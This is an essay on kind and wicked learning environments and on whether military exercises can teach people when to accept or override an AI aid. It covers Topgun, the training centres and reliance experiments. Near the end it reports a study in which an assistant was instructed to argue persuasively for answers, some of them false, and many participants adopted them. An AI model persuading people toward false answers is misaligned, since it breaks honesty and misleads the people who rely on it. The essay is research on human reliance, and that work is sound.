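# Kind and Wicked Learning Environments: Can Military Exercises Teach When to Rely on AI Aids?

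## Kind and wicked learning environments, and the decision to accept or override an AI aid

In the psychology of judgment, a learning environment is the set of conditions under which people make decisions and learn the results. It is kind when feedback is accurate and plentiful and the situations people learn from match those they will face later. It is wicked when feedback is missing, misleading or unrepresentative, so that people learn the wrong lessons from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the two terms in 2001 to explain why long experience makes some professionals excellent judges but gives others confidence without much skill.

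More and more military jobs require people to judge when to rely on an AI aid, which is software that gives a person an identification, a forecast, a target or a plan. Each recommendation requires an accept-or-override decision, in which the user either follows the aid or acts against it. Users have calibrated reliance if they follow the aid when it is likely to be right and override it when it is likely to be wrong. Armed forces build much of their judgment in exercises, because real operations are rare and mistakes in them kill people. Whether exercises can also build calibrated reliance depends on how kind they are for that skill, and an exercise that is kind for gunnery or navigation may be wicked for learning when to rely on an aid.

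### The doctor who was always right

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, begin with a story the medical author Lewis Thomas told about a physician at a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was known for recognising typhoid fever early. The physician believed he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues before announcing who had it. He was invariably correct, but he was also carrying the infection from mouth to mouth on his fingers.

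This doctor's examinations gave patients the typhoid that seemed to confirm his diagnoses. His feedback was plentiful and accurate, since the patients did develop typhoid, but he had no comparison group of patients whom he suspected of having the disease and had not touched. A run of correct predictions is weak evidence of skill unless we know why the predictions came true.

### Learning in one setting, deciding in another

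Hogarth and colleagues distinguish the learning setting, in which people learn something, from the target setting, in which they apply it, whereas textbook statistics treats past and future cases as random draws from one population. In their running example, a personnel manager learns from past hires how well a test predicts job performance, then uses the test on new candidates. The two settings can relate to each other in six ways, labelled A to F, and each has a military counterpart.

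In Case A, they match perfectly. The test predicts performance without error for both past and present candidates. If an aircraft-identification aid fails on every track beyond 100 kilometres and on none within that range, both in training and at sea, a crew that has worked out the rule knows exactly when to override the aid. Case B adds random error. The aid still fails more often at long range, but not always. The crew will sometimes override good advice, but what it learned in training still holds at sea.

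In Case C, the learning setting leaves out part of the target setting. The manager never sees how low scorers would have performed, because the firm did not hire them. A targeting cell has the same problem if it sends a drone to inspect only the buildings that its aid rates as probable weapons stores. It will learn how often high ratings are right, but nothing about the weapons stores that the aid rated low.

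Case D is the reverse, in that the target setting now includes only part of what people learned on, and they have not noticed. In the hiring example, the local university has lowered its admission standards, so the best candidates no longer apply. A military example is an aid that recognises tanks well in the open and badly under netting, with both kinds in the training set. Once the enemy puts all its tanks under netting, only the hard cases remain, but the operators still expect the average performance they remember.

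In Case E the two settings overlap, but something systematic distorts what people see. The firm gives its chosen candidates excellent mentors, which helps them do well and makes the test look better than it is. The typhoid doctor is another example. Another would be a battalion that sends its strongest patrols to the villages where its aid forecasts that insurgents are sheltering. The patrols' presence would draw fire, and the battalion would log every firefight as a correct forecast.

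In Case F, the settings have nothing in common, as when the manager judges candidates by their looks. Staff officers make the same mistake when they trust a plan because the software draws it on a crisp map.

Hogarth and colleagues class A and B as kind and the other four as wicked, though they allow for degrees. People can even predict worse after learning in a very noisy B than in some wicked environments. But the error from noise is random and shrinks as cases accumulate, whereas a systematic mismatch may persist however many cases people see. A longer exercise of the same kind will therefore not necessarily fix it. It is also hard for people to correct for a mismatch by themselves, because they assume by default that the two settings match, and even someone who knows that cases are missing has no clear rule for adjusting.

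Software updates can also break the match, a problem that doesn't arise in the hiring example. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) examines what happens when a developer updates an AI system whose users have already formed expectations about where it succeeds. If an update arrives between the exercise and the deployment, the crew's lessons can be out of date even if the terrain, the enemy and the crew stay the same.

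### What experience has to supply

Kahneman and Klein (2009) expected to disagree about intuitive judgment but mostly agreed. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who chose a good course within moments, usually without comparing it with any other. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* concludes that neither picture is general, and that reliable intuition depends on the environment in which someone learned. That environment must first be valid, meaning that the cues a person can observe have a stable relation to what happens next. For example, a burning building gives off signs before it collapses, but a share price gives almost no usable sign of where it will go, because traders have already acted on public information. Even with valid cues, people need prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal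 feedback.

An environment can be highly valid and still involve a good deal of chance. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, where the best moves reliably improve the odds but don't guarantee success. A commander can take bad advice from an aid and win, or rightly reject its advice and lose, and so can learn little from the result of a single engagement about whether the decision was right.

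People also cannot tell from their own confidence whether they have the skill. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israel Defense Forces, using field tests and an interview. After each assessment, he was convinced he could predict how the candidate would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he remained just as confident in them. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90 percent confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70 percent of the time. Weather forecasters are a well-known exception. It rained on 90 percent of the days for which they gave a 90 percent chance of rain. They forecast every day and learn within a day whether it rained. AI advice may widen the gap between confidence and accuracy.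 *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which unreliable advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident.

The psychologist James Shanteau had earlier collected evidence on which professions develop real expertise. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he argued that competence depends on the task as well as the expert, and that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts' competence because they had studied different kinds of work. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists of professions.

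| Evidence on experienced practitioners | Occupations |
| --- | --- |
| Good performance | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
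| Both, depending on the task | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau found that people tend to perform better when they judge static material. A photo interpreter mostly judges a fixed image, while an intelligence analyst studying the same enemy often has to judge what people will do.

Kahneman and Klein consider the bottom row normal for professionals and call it fractionated expertise. Auditors, for instance, can be expert with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Professionals and the people who watch them work have trouble seeing where their expertise ends. This is a source of overconfidence, because people carry the confidence they earned in one task into another where it isn't justified.

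### Learning where the aid goes wrong

An officer with twenty years at a radar screen may know aircraft, tactics and the local airspace intimately, but deciding when to override an identification aid also requires knowing the cases in which that software fails. Bansal and colleagues write the ideal form of this knowledge as a function, m: x → {T, F}, which gives, for every input x, whether the user trusts the aid to get it right. The regularity that the officer has to learn from experience is therefore the aid's pattern of errors. If the aid arrived last spring, the officer could not have learned that pattern in the years before.

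The pattern in an aid's errors can also be harder to find than the regularities of the battlefield. Larrick and Feiler observe that a financial analyst can become expert at valuing a company but can hardly become expert at predicting changes in its share price, because the price already reflects the known cues. The user of a good aid faces a similar problem. The aid has already weighed the track's speed, height and transponder code, so many of its remaining errors will be cases in which those cues mislead, and they are likely to mislead an operator looking at the same screen. To catch such errors, the operator needs either information the aid lacks, such as from a call to the civil air-traffic centre, or familiarity with the aid's own peculiarities.

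People can learn an AI's peculiarities when those peculiarities are simple. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a paper on an American research programme in explainable AI, describes experiments using AIs with deliberately planted faults to fight small battles in a computer game. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood the faults better made better choices about when to use the AI. They could also work around a fault while the AI was running, for instance by luring the enemy out of that quadrant. A planted fault is about as kind as an error pattern can be, because it follows a fixed rule and every cue in the rule is on the screen.

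Without such a rule people do less well. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing contrary evidence, and never fully learned its particular strengths and weaknesses. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), people saw how a human or a language model had answered one question and judged whether it would get another one right. Their more confident judgments were more accurate when a human had given the answers, but this link was much less clear for language models. One likely reason, from research by Dreyfuss and Raux summarised in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), is that people project onto a language model their own sense of what is hard, which does not apply to it.

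Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested a related idea on 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on further tasks, where a success earned 50 cents. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw failures on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw them on hard ones (25 cents). Ten examples with clear results were therefore enough to change people's general opinion of the tool, but the change was rather small. Someone who took the demonstrated success rate at face value would have gone from 45 cents to 25, though the participants also had to write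 their own prompts and may have doubted those. Calibrated reliance also requires more than a general opinion, because an operator who knows that an aid is right 80 percent of the time still does not know which recommendations to refuse.

### The four possible results

An aid's advice is right or wrong, and the user accepts or overrides it, so there are four possible outcomes. Accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice are successes. Following wrong advice is automation bias, a term that also covers failing to act because the user took the aid's silence to mean that nothing was there. Rejecting right advice is algorithm aversion. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call the two errors over-reliance and under-reliance. They distinguish both from trust, which is an attitude. People can trust a system highly and use it badly,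 or distrust it and have to use it anyway.

A count of the four results includes cases that don't measure reliance, such as when an operator has already identified an aircraft as hostile and then accepts the same answer from the aid. To exclude such cases, many researchers record the user's own answer before showing the aid's, and look only at disagreements in which one of the two was right. Relative AI reliance is how often users switched to the aid's answer when they were initially wrong and the aid was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users kept their answer when they were initially right and the aid was wrong. Both are proportions that would ideally equal 1, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains. An exercise can produce these figures only if someone records the operator's judgment before the recommendation appears. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed,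 20 included this step.

### Seeing half of the results

Suppose an aid labels 100 aircraft as hostile or not hostile and gets 80 right. The user accepts 70 of its labels and overrides 30.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 63 | 7 (automation bias) | 70 |
| Overridden | 17 (algorithm aversion) | 13 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the user learns the result only after accepting the advice, the visible record is 63 right out of 70, or 90 percent. That looks like the record of someone who knows when to trust the aid, but it omits the 17 needless overrides.

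This user has some skill, having overridden 65 percent of the wrong labels (13 of 20) and only 21 percent of the right ones (17 of 80). Even so, user and aid together got 76 aircraft right (63 right labels accepted and 13 wrong ones overridden), while accepting every label would have got 80 right. When there are two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding improves the results only if the aid is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden, and here it was wrong in 13 of 30. If the errors are not equally harmful, the overrides could still have been worth making. They prevented 13 wrong acceptances but caused 17 needless rejections, so they were worthwhile if a wrong acceptance is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a needless rejection, which may well be true in air defence. But the user cannot do this calculation, because the 13 and the 17 both come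 from the row that nobody showed.

The visible row shows the user 63 correct labels out of 70, which is consistent with the aid being right anywhere from 63 to 93 times in 100. It was right 63 times if all 30 overridden labels were wrong, in which case every override was correct, and 93 times if all 30 were right, in which case every override was a mistake.

Larrick and Feiler note that managers learn how the people they hired turned out but rarely how the rejected candidates would have done, so they cannot tell whether their selection cues work. Military users of an AI aid can have the same problem with the advice they accept, or the opposite one, where they learn only about the advice they overrode. If a unit investigates only its overrides, it finds that the aid was right in 17 of 30 cases and concludes that the software is little better than chance, but it does not learn about the 7 cases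 in which it accepted wrong advice.

One-sided feedback does further damage when a learner's opinion of an option determines whether they keep using it. Someone who has burned a hand on a stove may avoid all stoves, including cold ones, and so never learn that some are safe to touch. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. Learners discover that they have overrated an option because they keep using it, but they stop using options they underrate and so don't get the experience that would correct them.

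Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that a learner can form a biased belief about an option without giving it up. In his example the true average payoff is zero. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. Ten further results shrink an early average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while a single further result shrinks an early average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of the learners' final averages is −0.141, and about 59 percent of learners end with a negative opinion of a neutral option, even though they correctly averaged the results they saw.

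The same thing can happen to an aid that fails by chance on the first morning of an exercise. The crew consults it less and so has fewer occasions to change its mind. The effect depends on the crew not seeing how the aid performs when they don't use it. If the exercise staff report the ground truth (the correct answer against which a decision can be checked) for every recommendation, whether or not the crew followed it, the asymmetry goes away.

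### Four questions for any exercise

These conditions turn into four questions that one can put to any exercise in which people use an AI aid.

1. Are there cues that show when the aid errs? This is the validity condition, applied to the software instead of the enemy. The cues have to be visible to the user before the decision. Range, weather or a lost sensor feed might serve, if the aid's errors do in fact follow them.

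2. Is the verdict on each decision correct and prompt? Outcome feedback means being told, after a decision, what the right answer was or what happened, and in war those can differ, because bad advice sometimes precedes a victory. The verdict also has to cover overridden advice. Armies usually deliver their verdicts in an after-action review, the structured discussion after an exercise of what was planned, what happened and why. That discussion can grade an accept-or-override decision only if somebody kept both the aid's recommendation and the ground truth.

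3. Are there enough decisions? The count that matters is the number of errors the user gets to see, and a good aid supplies few. If an aid is wrong twice in 100 cases and a crew makes 50 decisions with it, the chance that the crew sees no error at all is 0.98 to the 50th power, or 36 percent. More than a third of such crews would go home having met a flawless machine. Working out which circumstances produce the errors takes many more cases than finding out that errors occur.

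4. Does the exercise resemble the operation? This asks whether the learning setting matches the target setting: the same mix of targets and bystanders, an enemy who hides and deceives in the same way, the same version of the software.

Each condition is necessary, so good answers to three of the questions do not make up for a bad answer to the other.

### When a staff has time to check

One objection is that Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, judgment that comes to mind quickly and without awareness of the cues behind it. A headquarters, however, may have hours to examine a course of action (a candidate plan for the commander) from an AI aid. It can rerun the numbers, ask a second officer or task another sensor. The Marine Corps Association's *Cultivating Critical and Strategic Thinkers* sets out the view of Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, that commanders who recognise no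 pattern should work out the logic of the situation by deliberate, empirical problem solving. A staff that does so has no obvious need for trained intuition about the aid's mistakes.

Experiments give this some support. Raees and Papangelis list several measures that improved reliance, including second opinions and cognitive forcing, which makes users think a case through before they settle on the aid's answer. Merely displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect. It is unclear how far these results apply to a military staff, since 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and many of the tasks were unrelated to the participants' own work.

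Deliberation also requires useful evidence. Philip Tetlock tracked political experts' long-term forecasts for years. The experts were educated, experienced and free to deliberate, but they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A staff that checks an aid's target against the same drone footage the aid used spends time but gains no independent evidence.

A staff that checks every recommendation gets little help from the aid. If it checks only some, somebody has to choose which ones, usually quickly and by feel, and the conditions for trustworthy intuition apply to that choice too. Kahneman and Klein note that checking takes effort and that people often skip it even when it is easy. About half of the students at top American universities give the wrong answer to a well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball, although a few seconds of addition would expose the mistake. Selective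 checking also makes feedback one-sided again, because a staff that checks only suspicious recommendations never finds out about the plausible ones that were wrong.

The objection holds where a staff has time to check a recommendation against a source the aid did not use. The staff can then find out whether that recommendation is right without knowing how the aid usually performs. The objection fails for a crew with a minute to identify an aircraft, and probably for a targeting cell with hundreds of recommendations a day. Even there, no crew has to learn everything from its own cases. Larrick and Feiler draw a comparison with medicine, where students learn from thousands of past studies before they see a patient. An armed force could pool all its crews' experience in the same way, provided someone had recorded, for each case, what the aid recommended, what the crew did and what was actually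 there.

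## Fighter schools and combat training centres: exercises with measured results

American forces have kept detailed records of mock battles at combat training centres since the 1970s. A visiting unit fights a resident enemy, then works out with its trainers what went wrong. These centres supply some of the best evidence that exercises can teach skills that hold up in war, but their records don't cover how well anyone used an AI aid.

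### How a training centre produces feedback

The Navy opened the first centre, the Fighter Weapons School, known as Topgun, near San Diego in late 1968. The Army's National Training Center, at Fort Irwin in the Californian desert, began taking battalions in 1981. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in *Training Superiority & Training Surprise* (2001) that such centres combine a skilled and independent opposing force, an instrumented range, a frank review after each engagement and a general expectation that visitors will fail.

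A battalion spends about two weeks at Fort Irwin. Its opponents are soldiers whose regular job is to play the enemy, using the enemy's equipment and tactics. Weapons fire laser pulses instead of shells, sensors register the hits, and instruments on the range track the vehicles' movements. The centre's staff reconstruct the battle from these data, and the unit has an after-action review within hours.

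The Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s. Before that, a senior officer would lecture the unit on its faults, which the Army came to think did more harm than good, according to *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing in radiology. In these reviews, the leader asks open questions, and the soldiers work out for themselves what happened and why.

Crews can settle arguments about what happened in an engagement by replaying it. When pilots had only their memories, the first to reach the blackboard tended to win the argument in the debriefing. Watts (2008), in *US Combat Training, Operational Art, and Strategic Competence*, writes that instrumented ranges let crews watch the engagement again on a screen and gave them "unassailable ground truth, especially on mistakes".

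According to the Defense Science Board, 58 combined-arms teams were about fifteen times as likely to win an engagement after two weeks at the National Training Center. If this is a ratio of probabilities, the teams won at most about one engagement in fifteen when they arrived, so the expectation of failure was realistic. But the board measured the improvement at the centre, against the same opposing force, and admitted that the data were sparse. Some of the gain may have come from getting to know that opponent.

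### Topgun and the air war over Vietnam

Combat results are a harder test. By 1968, Navy crews in the F-4 Phantom, the service's newest fighter, were losing more fights with North Vietnamese MiGs than they won. The Navy had Captain Frank Ault investigate, and his report led to the creation of Topgun. Its students spent 75 hours in the classroom and 45 in the air, flying against smaller aircraft that handled like MiGs, and then returned to their squadrons to teach the others. More than 200 had taken the course by mid-1972, when the air war had resumed after a long bombing halt.

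The following counts of aircraft shot down in air combat come from Watts and from Angevine (2020), in *Adapting to Disruption*.

| | MiGs shot down | US aircraft lost to MiGs | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navy Phantoms, October 1967 to October 1968 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Navy Phantoms, January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 | 2 | 12 to 1 |
| Air Force, October 1967 to March 1968 | 27 | 24 | 1.1 to 1 |
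| Air Force, January 1972 to January 1973 | 48 | 24 | 2 to 1 |

Watts calls the Navy's change a twenty-four-fold improvement and gives Topgun most of the credit. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, even with so few fights. If the Navy's underlying odds had stayed the same, an improvement this large would occur only about once in 800 times. That calculation probably understates the role of chance, because it treats the fights as independent even though eight of the Navy's victories came on a single day.

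The figure of twenty-four exaggerates the change, however. The Navy set up Topgun in response to a very bad year, and very bad years tend to be followed by better ones anyway. Even the Air Force, which started nothing comparable until October 1972, improved on its worst months. Before 1969, the Navy's overall ratio was about 2 to 1 according to the Defense Science Board, or 2.42 to 1 according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Topgun Getting It Right*. Both sources put the later ratio at 12.5 to 1, a five- or sixfold rise.

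William Sayers, a former US intelligence analyst, rejects the Topgun explanation in a 2018 article on HistoryNet. Navy aircraft attacked from the sea, covered by ships' radar, so MiGs had little chance to get behind them. Most Air Force bombers flew in overland from Thailand with poor radar cover, and ground controllers steered the fast MiG-21 onto them from behind. The crews of 81 percent of all American aircraft lost in these fights noticed the attack too late to defend themselves or not at all, so better dogfighting skills would not have helped them much. Only about a third of the Navy's decisive fights were with the MiG-21.

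The Air Force's later results support Sayers. In August 1972 it began warning its pilots from a control centre called Teaball, which combined radar data with intercepted enemy radio calls. Hankins (2019), in *Making a MiG-Killer*, counts 21 MiGs shot down for six losses by October, and Teaball was out of action for five of the six losses. He concludes that "Top Gun worked, but 'Teaball' worked better."

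Geography and radar can explain why the Navy did better than the Air Force in 1972. They explain much less of the Navy's improvement since 1968, because it was already flying from the sea then and its ships had received their improved radar in early 1967. Two other things had changed. The Navy had a new version of the heat-seeking Sidewinder missile, which scored 23 kills in 50 firings, whereas the Air Force's latest version scored 4 in 31 attempts. The North Vietnamese had also changed their tactics. In the spring of 1972 they came up to fight head-on, and on 10 May the Navy shot down eight of them without loss. They then went back to ambushes, and for the rest of the war the Navy's record was 11 victories to 3 losses.

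Even the missile results depend partly on training. Ault had found that Phantom crews fired too few missiles in training to be ready to use them in combat (War on the Rocks, 2019). Angevine considers most of the other possible causes, including an Air Force pilot-rotation policy that sent less and less experienced crews to the war, and still concludes that training was the key difference. Air Force crews interviewed after the war thought so too. Navy pilots reported that fighting MiGs was "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good". Training very probably helped a good deal, but 26 fights are too few to separate its effect from the effects of the missile and the enemy's tactics.

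### A lesson in relying on a missile

Topgun also taught its students which weapons to rely on. Besides Sidewinders, the Phantom carried the radar-guided Sparrow, which tests before the war had predicted would hit 71 percent of the time. Between 1965 and 1968 crews fired about 330 Sparrows and got about 27 kills, a success rate below 9 percent. The testers had mostly fired at drones that flew high and did not manoeuvre, and they had boosted the radar echo of many of them. In Hogarth's terms, the learning setting differed systematically from the target setting. The testers also explained away feedback that might have warned them, blaming missile failures on poor maintenance or badly run tests.

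Topgun's instructors told students to avoid the Sparrow missile, and Navy crews scored 23 of their 24 kills in 1972–73 with the Sidewinder. An Air Force general noted in 1972 that his service's crews still thought the Sparrow was better. Those crews used it for 30 of their 48 kills.

This is encouraging because it shows a school correcting misplaced trust in equipment. But the Navy had recognised the Sparrow's unreliability by 1968, before Topgun had taught anyone, so the school was passing on a lesson from combat. The lesson was also simple, because pilots could prefer another missile without being able to tell which individual Sparrow would fail, whereas the user of an AI aid has to judge individual recommendations.

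### Evidence on the after-action review

The Vietnam figures do not isolate the effect of any one part of the training. They are not evidence that instruments helped, because the Navy received its first instrumented air-combat range only in the autumn of 1972, too late to affect that year's main battles. There is separate evidence for the value of the review itself.

In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples from 31 studies, most of them medical or military simulations, with a total sample size of 2,136. People and teams who held debriefs, which took only 18 minutes on average, outperformed the comparison groups by 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three extreme studies. The paper describes 0.67 as an improvement of about 25 percent, but this corresponds to moving from the middle of the comparison group to about its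 75th percentile, not to scoring one quarter higher.

The paper is less conclusive on what makes a debrief work. Team debriefs about teamwork had an effect of 1.20 when researchers measured the team's performance and 0.41 when they measured individuals', which suggests that a review should focus on whatever the trainers want to improve. Without the extreme studies, though, the 1.20 falls to 0.55. Debriefs with a facilitator had three times the effect of those without (0.75 against 0.25), but only two samples had no facilitator. Video and similar aids made almost no difference (0.66 with them, 0.62 without). Effects were much larger for subjective ratings of performance (1.07) than for objective measures (0.58). Many of the studies did not assign participants at random, so some of the apparent benefit may reflect differences between the groups.

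In *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)*, Keiser and Arthur (2020) combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a larger average effect of 0.79. Unlike the earlier paper, they found that objective records of the performance consistently made reviews more effective. Matching the review to the individual or the team did too. Highly structured reviews worked better than looser ones in the military, but not in healthcare. Because Keiser and Arthur had more evidence than the earlier paper, a training centre has reason to keep both its recordings and its fixed format.

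Their average, however, also covers outcomes other than performance, including knowledge, teamwork, satisfaction and confidence, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child-welfare agencies. More confidence is welcome in most training, but it could be harmful when crews are learning when to rely on an AI aid, because a crew may leave the review surer of its judgment about the aid without judging any better.

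### How kind these exercises are for fighting

Air combat gives pilots good cues. A pilot can see where an opponent's aircraft is and how it is turning, and physics limits what it can do next. Watts notes that pilots have added few, if any, basic fighter manoeuvres to the repertoire since 1964. The feedback is also good, since the range records who hit whom and the crew hears the results the same day.

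Pilots make only a few decisions in this training, but enough to start with. Red Flag, the Air Force's version, aims to give a novice seven or eight combats, because pilots had suffered most of their losses in their first ten missions. Pilots can learn very quickly at this stage. At the Navy's school for attacking ground targets, 14 hours of flying cut the average bombing error from about 200 feet to 60, and the error had halved after four hours. But 45 days after pilots left the school, their error was back at 200 feet. Over Iraq in 1998, about four months after their training, Navy crews hit 40 percent of their targets on the first night and 70 percent by the third. Pilots quickly regain a skill they have learned before, though these crews did so in combat.

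How closely an exercise resembles the real operation depends on the opposing force, which is expensive and easy to neglect. By 2001 the Air Force had largely given up its dedicated opponents at Red Flag and was borrowing pilots from ordinary squadrons, who flew the same types of aircraft as the trainees. CIMSEC's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 1* describes Navy exercises in which the rules constrained the opposing force so heavily that it rarely won. Crews that win under such rules can't tell which of their tactics would fail against an unconstrained enemy.

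### Adding the AI aid to the record

Suppose a crew at such a centre fires on a friendly helicopter. The range data show the shot and the hit, but not whether an identification aid had labelled the helicopter hostile or the crew had overruled a "friendly" label. In the first case the crew may need to trust the aid less, and in the second case more, so reviewers who see only the range data could easily teach the wrong lesson.

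The centre would therefore have to log the aid's recommendations, with the time and software version, along with the user's decisions and, as in the reliance experiments, the judgments the user made before seeing the recommendations. The correct answer is easy to establish, at least for identification, because the staff know which aircraft they sent up as enemies, whereas a real air defence crew may never learn the identity of an aircraft it chose not to shoot at.

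The earlier judgment is hard to obtain. An operator with seconds to act has no time to fill in a form, and asking during the review is too late, because people who know how something turned out tend to misremember what they expected. The staff could delay the aid's label for a few seconds on a random sample of tracks and log what the operator calls them in the meantime, though this would make the job slightly less realistic. Or they could replay the same tracks without labels to a second crew of similar experience. This would leave the exercise undisturbed but show only how such crews judge on average.

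A training centre is well placed to pool crews' experience because many units pass through it. Suppose an aid is wrong 5 percent of the time and gives a crew five recommendations in each of eight mock combats. On average, the crew sees two errors, which teach it almost nothing about when the aid fails. Twenty such crews see 40 errors in 800 recommendations. If 30 of those errors are among the 200 recommendations about long-range tracks, the aid's error rate is 15 percent at long range and under 2 percent elsewhere. The centre can teach this to the next crew at the start of its training. Since the aid is still right 85 percent of the time at long range, the sensible lesson would be to check its recommendations there rather than reject them.

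Crews can use this kind of knowledge. In 1999, Navy submariners spent two days with a desktop program that showed how sound was travelling around their boat and where their sonar would work. The Defense Science Board reported that in five-day exercises with eight submarines, the area they could cover grew more than tenfold. Sonar is a favourable case because its blind spots follow from the physics of sound in water, whereas an AI aid's errors may have no such regular cause.

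Using friendly aircraft to play the enemy causes a problem when crews train with an AI aid. When an American F-16 plays a MiG, everyone agrees to treat it as a MiG, but an aid that identifies aircraft from their radar returns may correctly report an F-16. The staff could feed the aid simulated returns instead, but then the crew would learn how it errs on simulated data. The staff would also need opponents who try to fool the aid as a real enemy would, with decoys or false transponder codes, because flying like the enemy does not test how the aid handles deception.

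The review would have to change as well. Soldiers want to discuss the engagements they lost, so wrong advice that did no harm would get little attention, and needless overrides would get even less. Underuse of equipment can go unnoticed for years. The Army's TOW anti-tank missile reached 3.75 kilometres in tests in 1972, but the Army did not find until the late 1980s that crews in training were using it only to about 1.5 kilometres, because nobody had trained them to shoot farther. A facilitator with a full log could pick cases for discussion from all four combinations of right or wrong advice and acceptance or override, including cases from battles the unit won.

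## Experiments on AI advice with immediate, missing and delayed answers

A training centre that logs an aid's recommendations could show a crew the right answer after each one. Several experiments, mostly with students and online volunteers, have tested whether such feedback changes how people use AI advice. In some, participants see the correct answer straight after each decision, while in others they never see it or get only a combined score for many decisions.

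### An assistant with a fixed record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, controlled how often a language model was right and measured how much people kept following it. Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. Participants got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing.

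They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers gave the assistant an answer to defend, true or false, and told it to be as persuasive as possible. Participants knew only that they were talking to an adviser that might not always be correct. They answered each question again after discussing it, and the average conversation lasted just over a minute.

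The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, two or none of them. Each conversation covered a question the participant had answered with high confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched answers.

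Some people would have switched answers by chance. Jones and colleagues assumed that someone with confidence c, on a scale from 0 to 1, does this with probability (1 − c)/2, so a person with no confidence would switch half the time and a person who was certain would never switch. In Experiment 1, the fifth question was one the participant was unsure about. Average confidence was 21 percent, which gives a chance rate of about 40 percent.

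The table gives the percentage of participants who adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| | Right four times | Right twice | Never right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, correct answers shown | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| Experiment 2, no answers shown | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| Experiment 3, correct answers shown | 67 | not tested | 21 |
| Experiment 3, no answers shown | 38 | not tested | 48 |

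The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after every conversation, and they relied less on an assistant with a bad record. But of the 37 whose assistant had just been wrong four times in a row, 61 percent adopted its fifth answer. With so small a group, the true rate could plausibly be between about 45 and 77 percent, but even 45 percent is above the switching rate of about 40 percent expected from participants who considered the assistant useless and ignored it. Participants who noticed that it was wrong every time should never have switched, because with two possible answers, the correct one is always the one that a consistently wrong assistant does not give.

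These participants recognised that the assistant was bad. In a survey after the last conversation, they correctly reported that it made many errors and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, against 4.1 for the assistant that had always been right. How much they resisted it depended on how confident they were in their own answers. In the fourth conversation, when they were confident, only 35 percent of those who disagreed with the assistant gave in. In the fifth, when they were unsure, most of them gave in, despite having seen the assistant fail four times. Military users will often be unsure when they consult an aid, because that is when they want help.

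### The same conversations without the answers

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The assistant's record now made no difference. The assistant persuaded 89 percent of participants after giving four wrong answers and 90 percent after giving four right ones, and participants showed no sign of growing warier from one conversation to the next.

The students in the first two experiments might have differed in some other way, since the experiments took place at different times. Experiment 3 removed this doubt by randomly assigning 420 students to see the correct answers or not. It was also a harder test of persuasion, because the fifth question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average. The assistant was therefore always wrong on it, and the chance rate was below 3 percent. Among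 students who saw the answers, 67 percent gave in to an assistant that had always been right and 21 percent to one that had always been wrong. Among those who did not, 38 percent gave in to the first and 48 percent to the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

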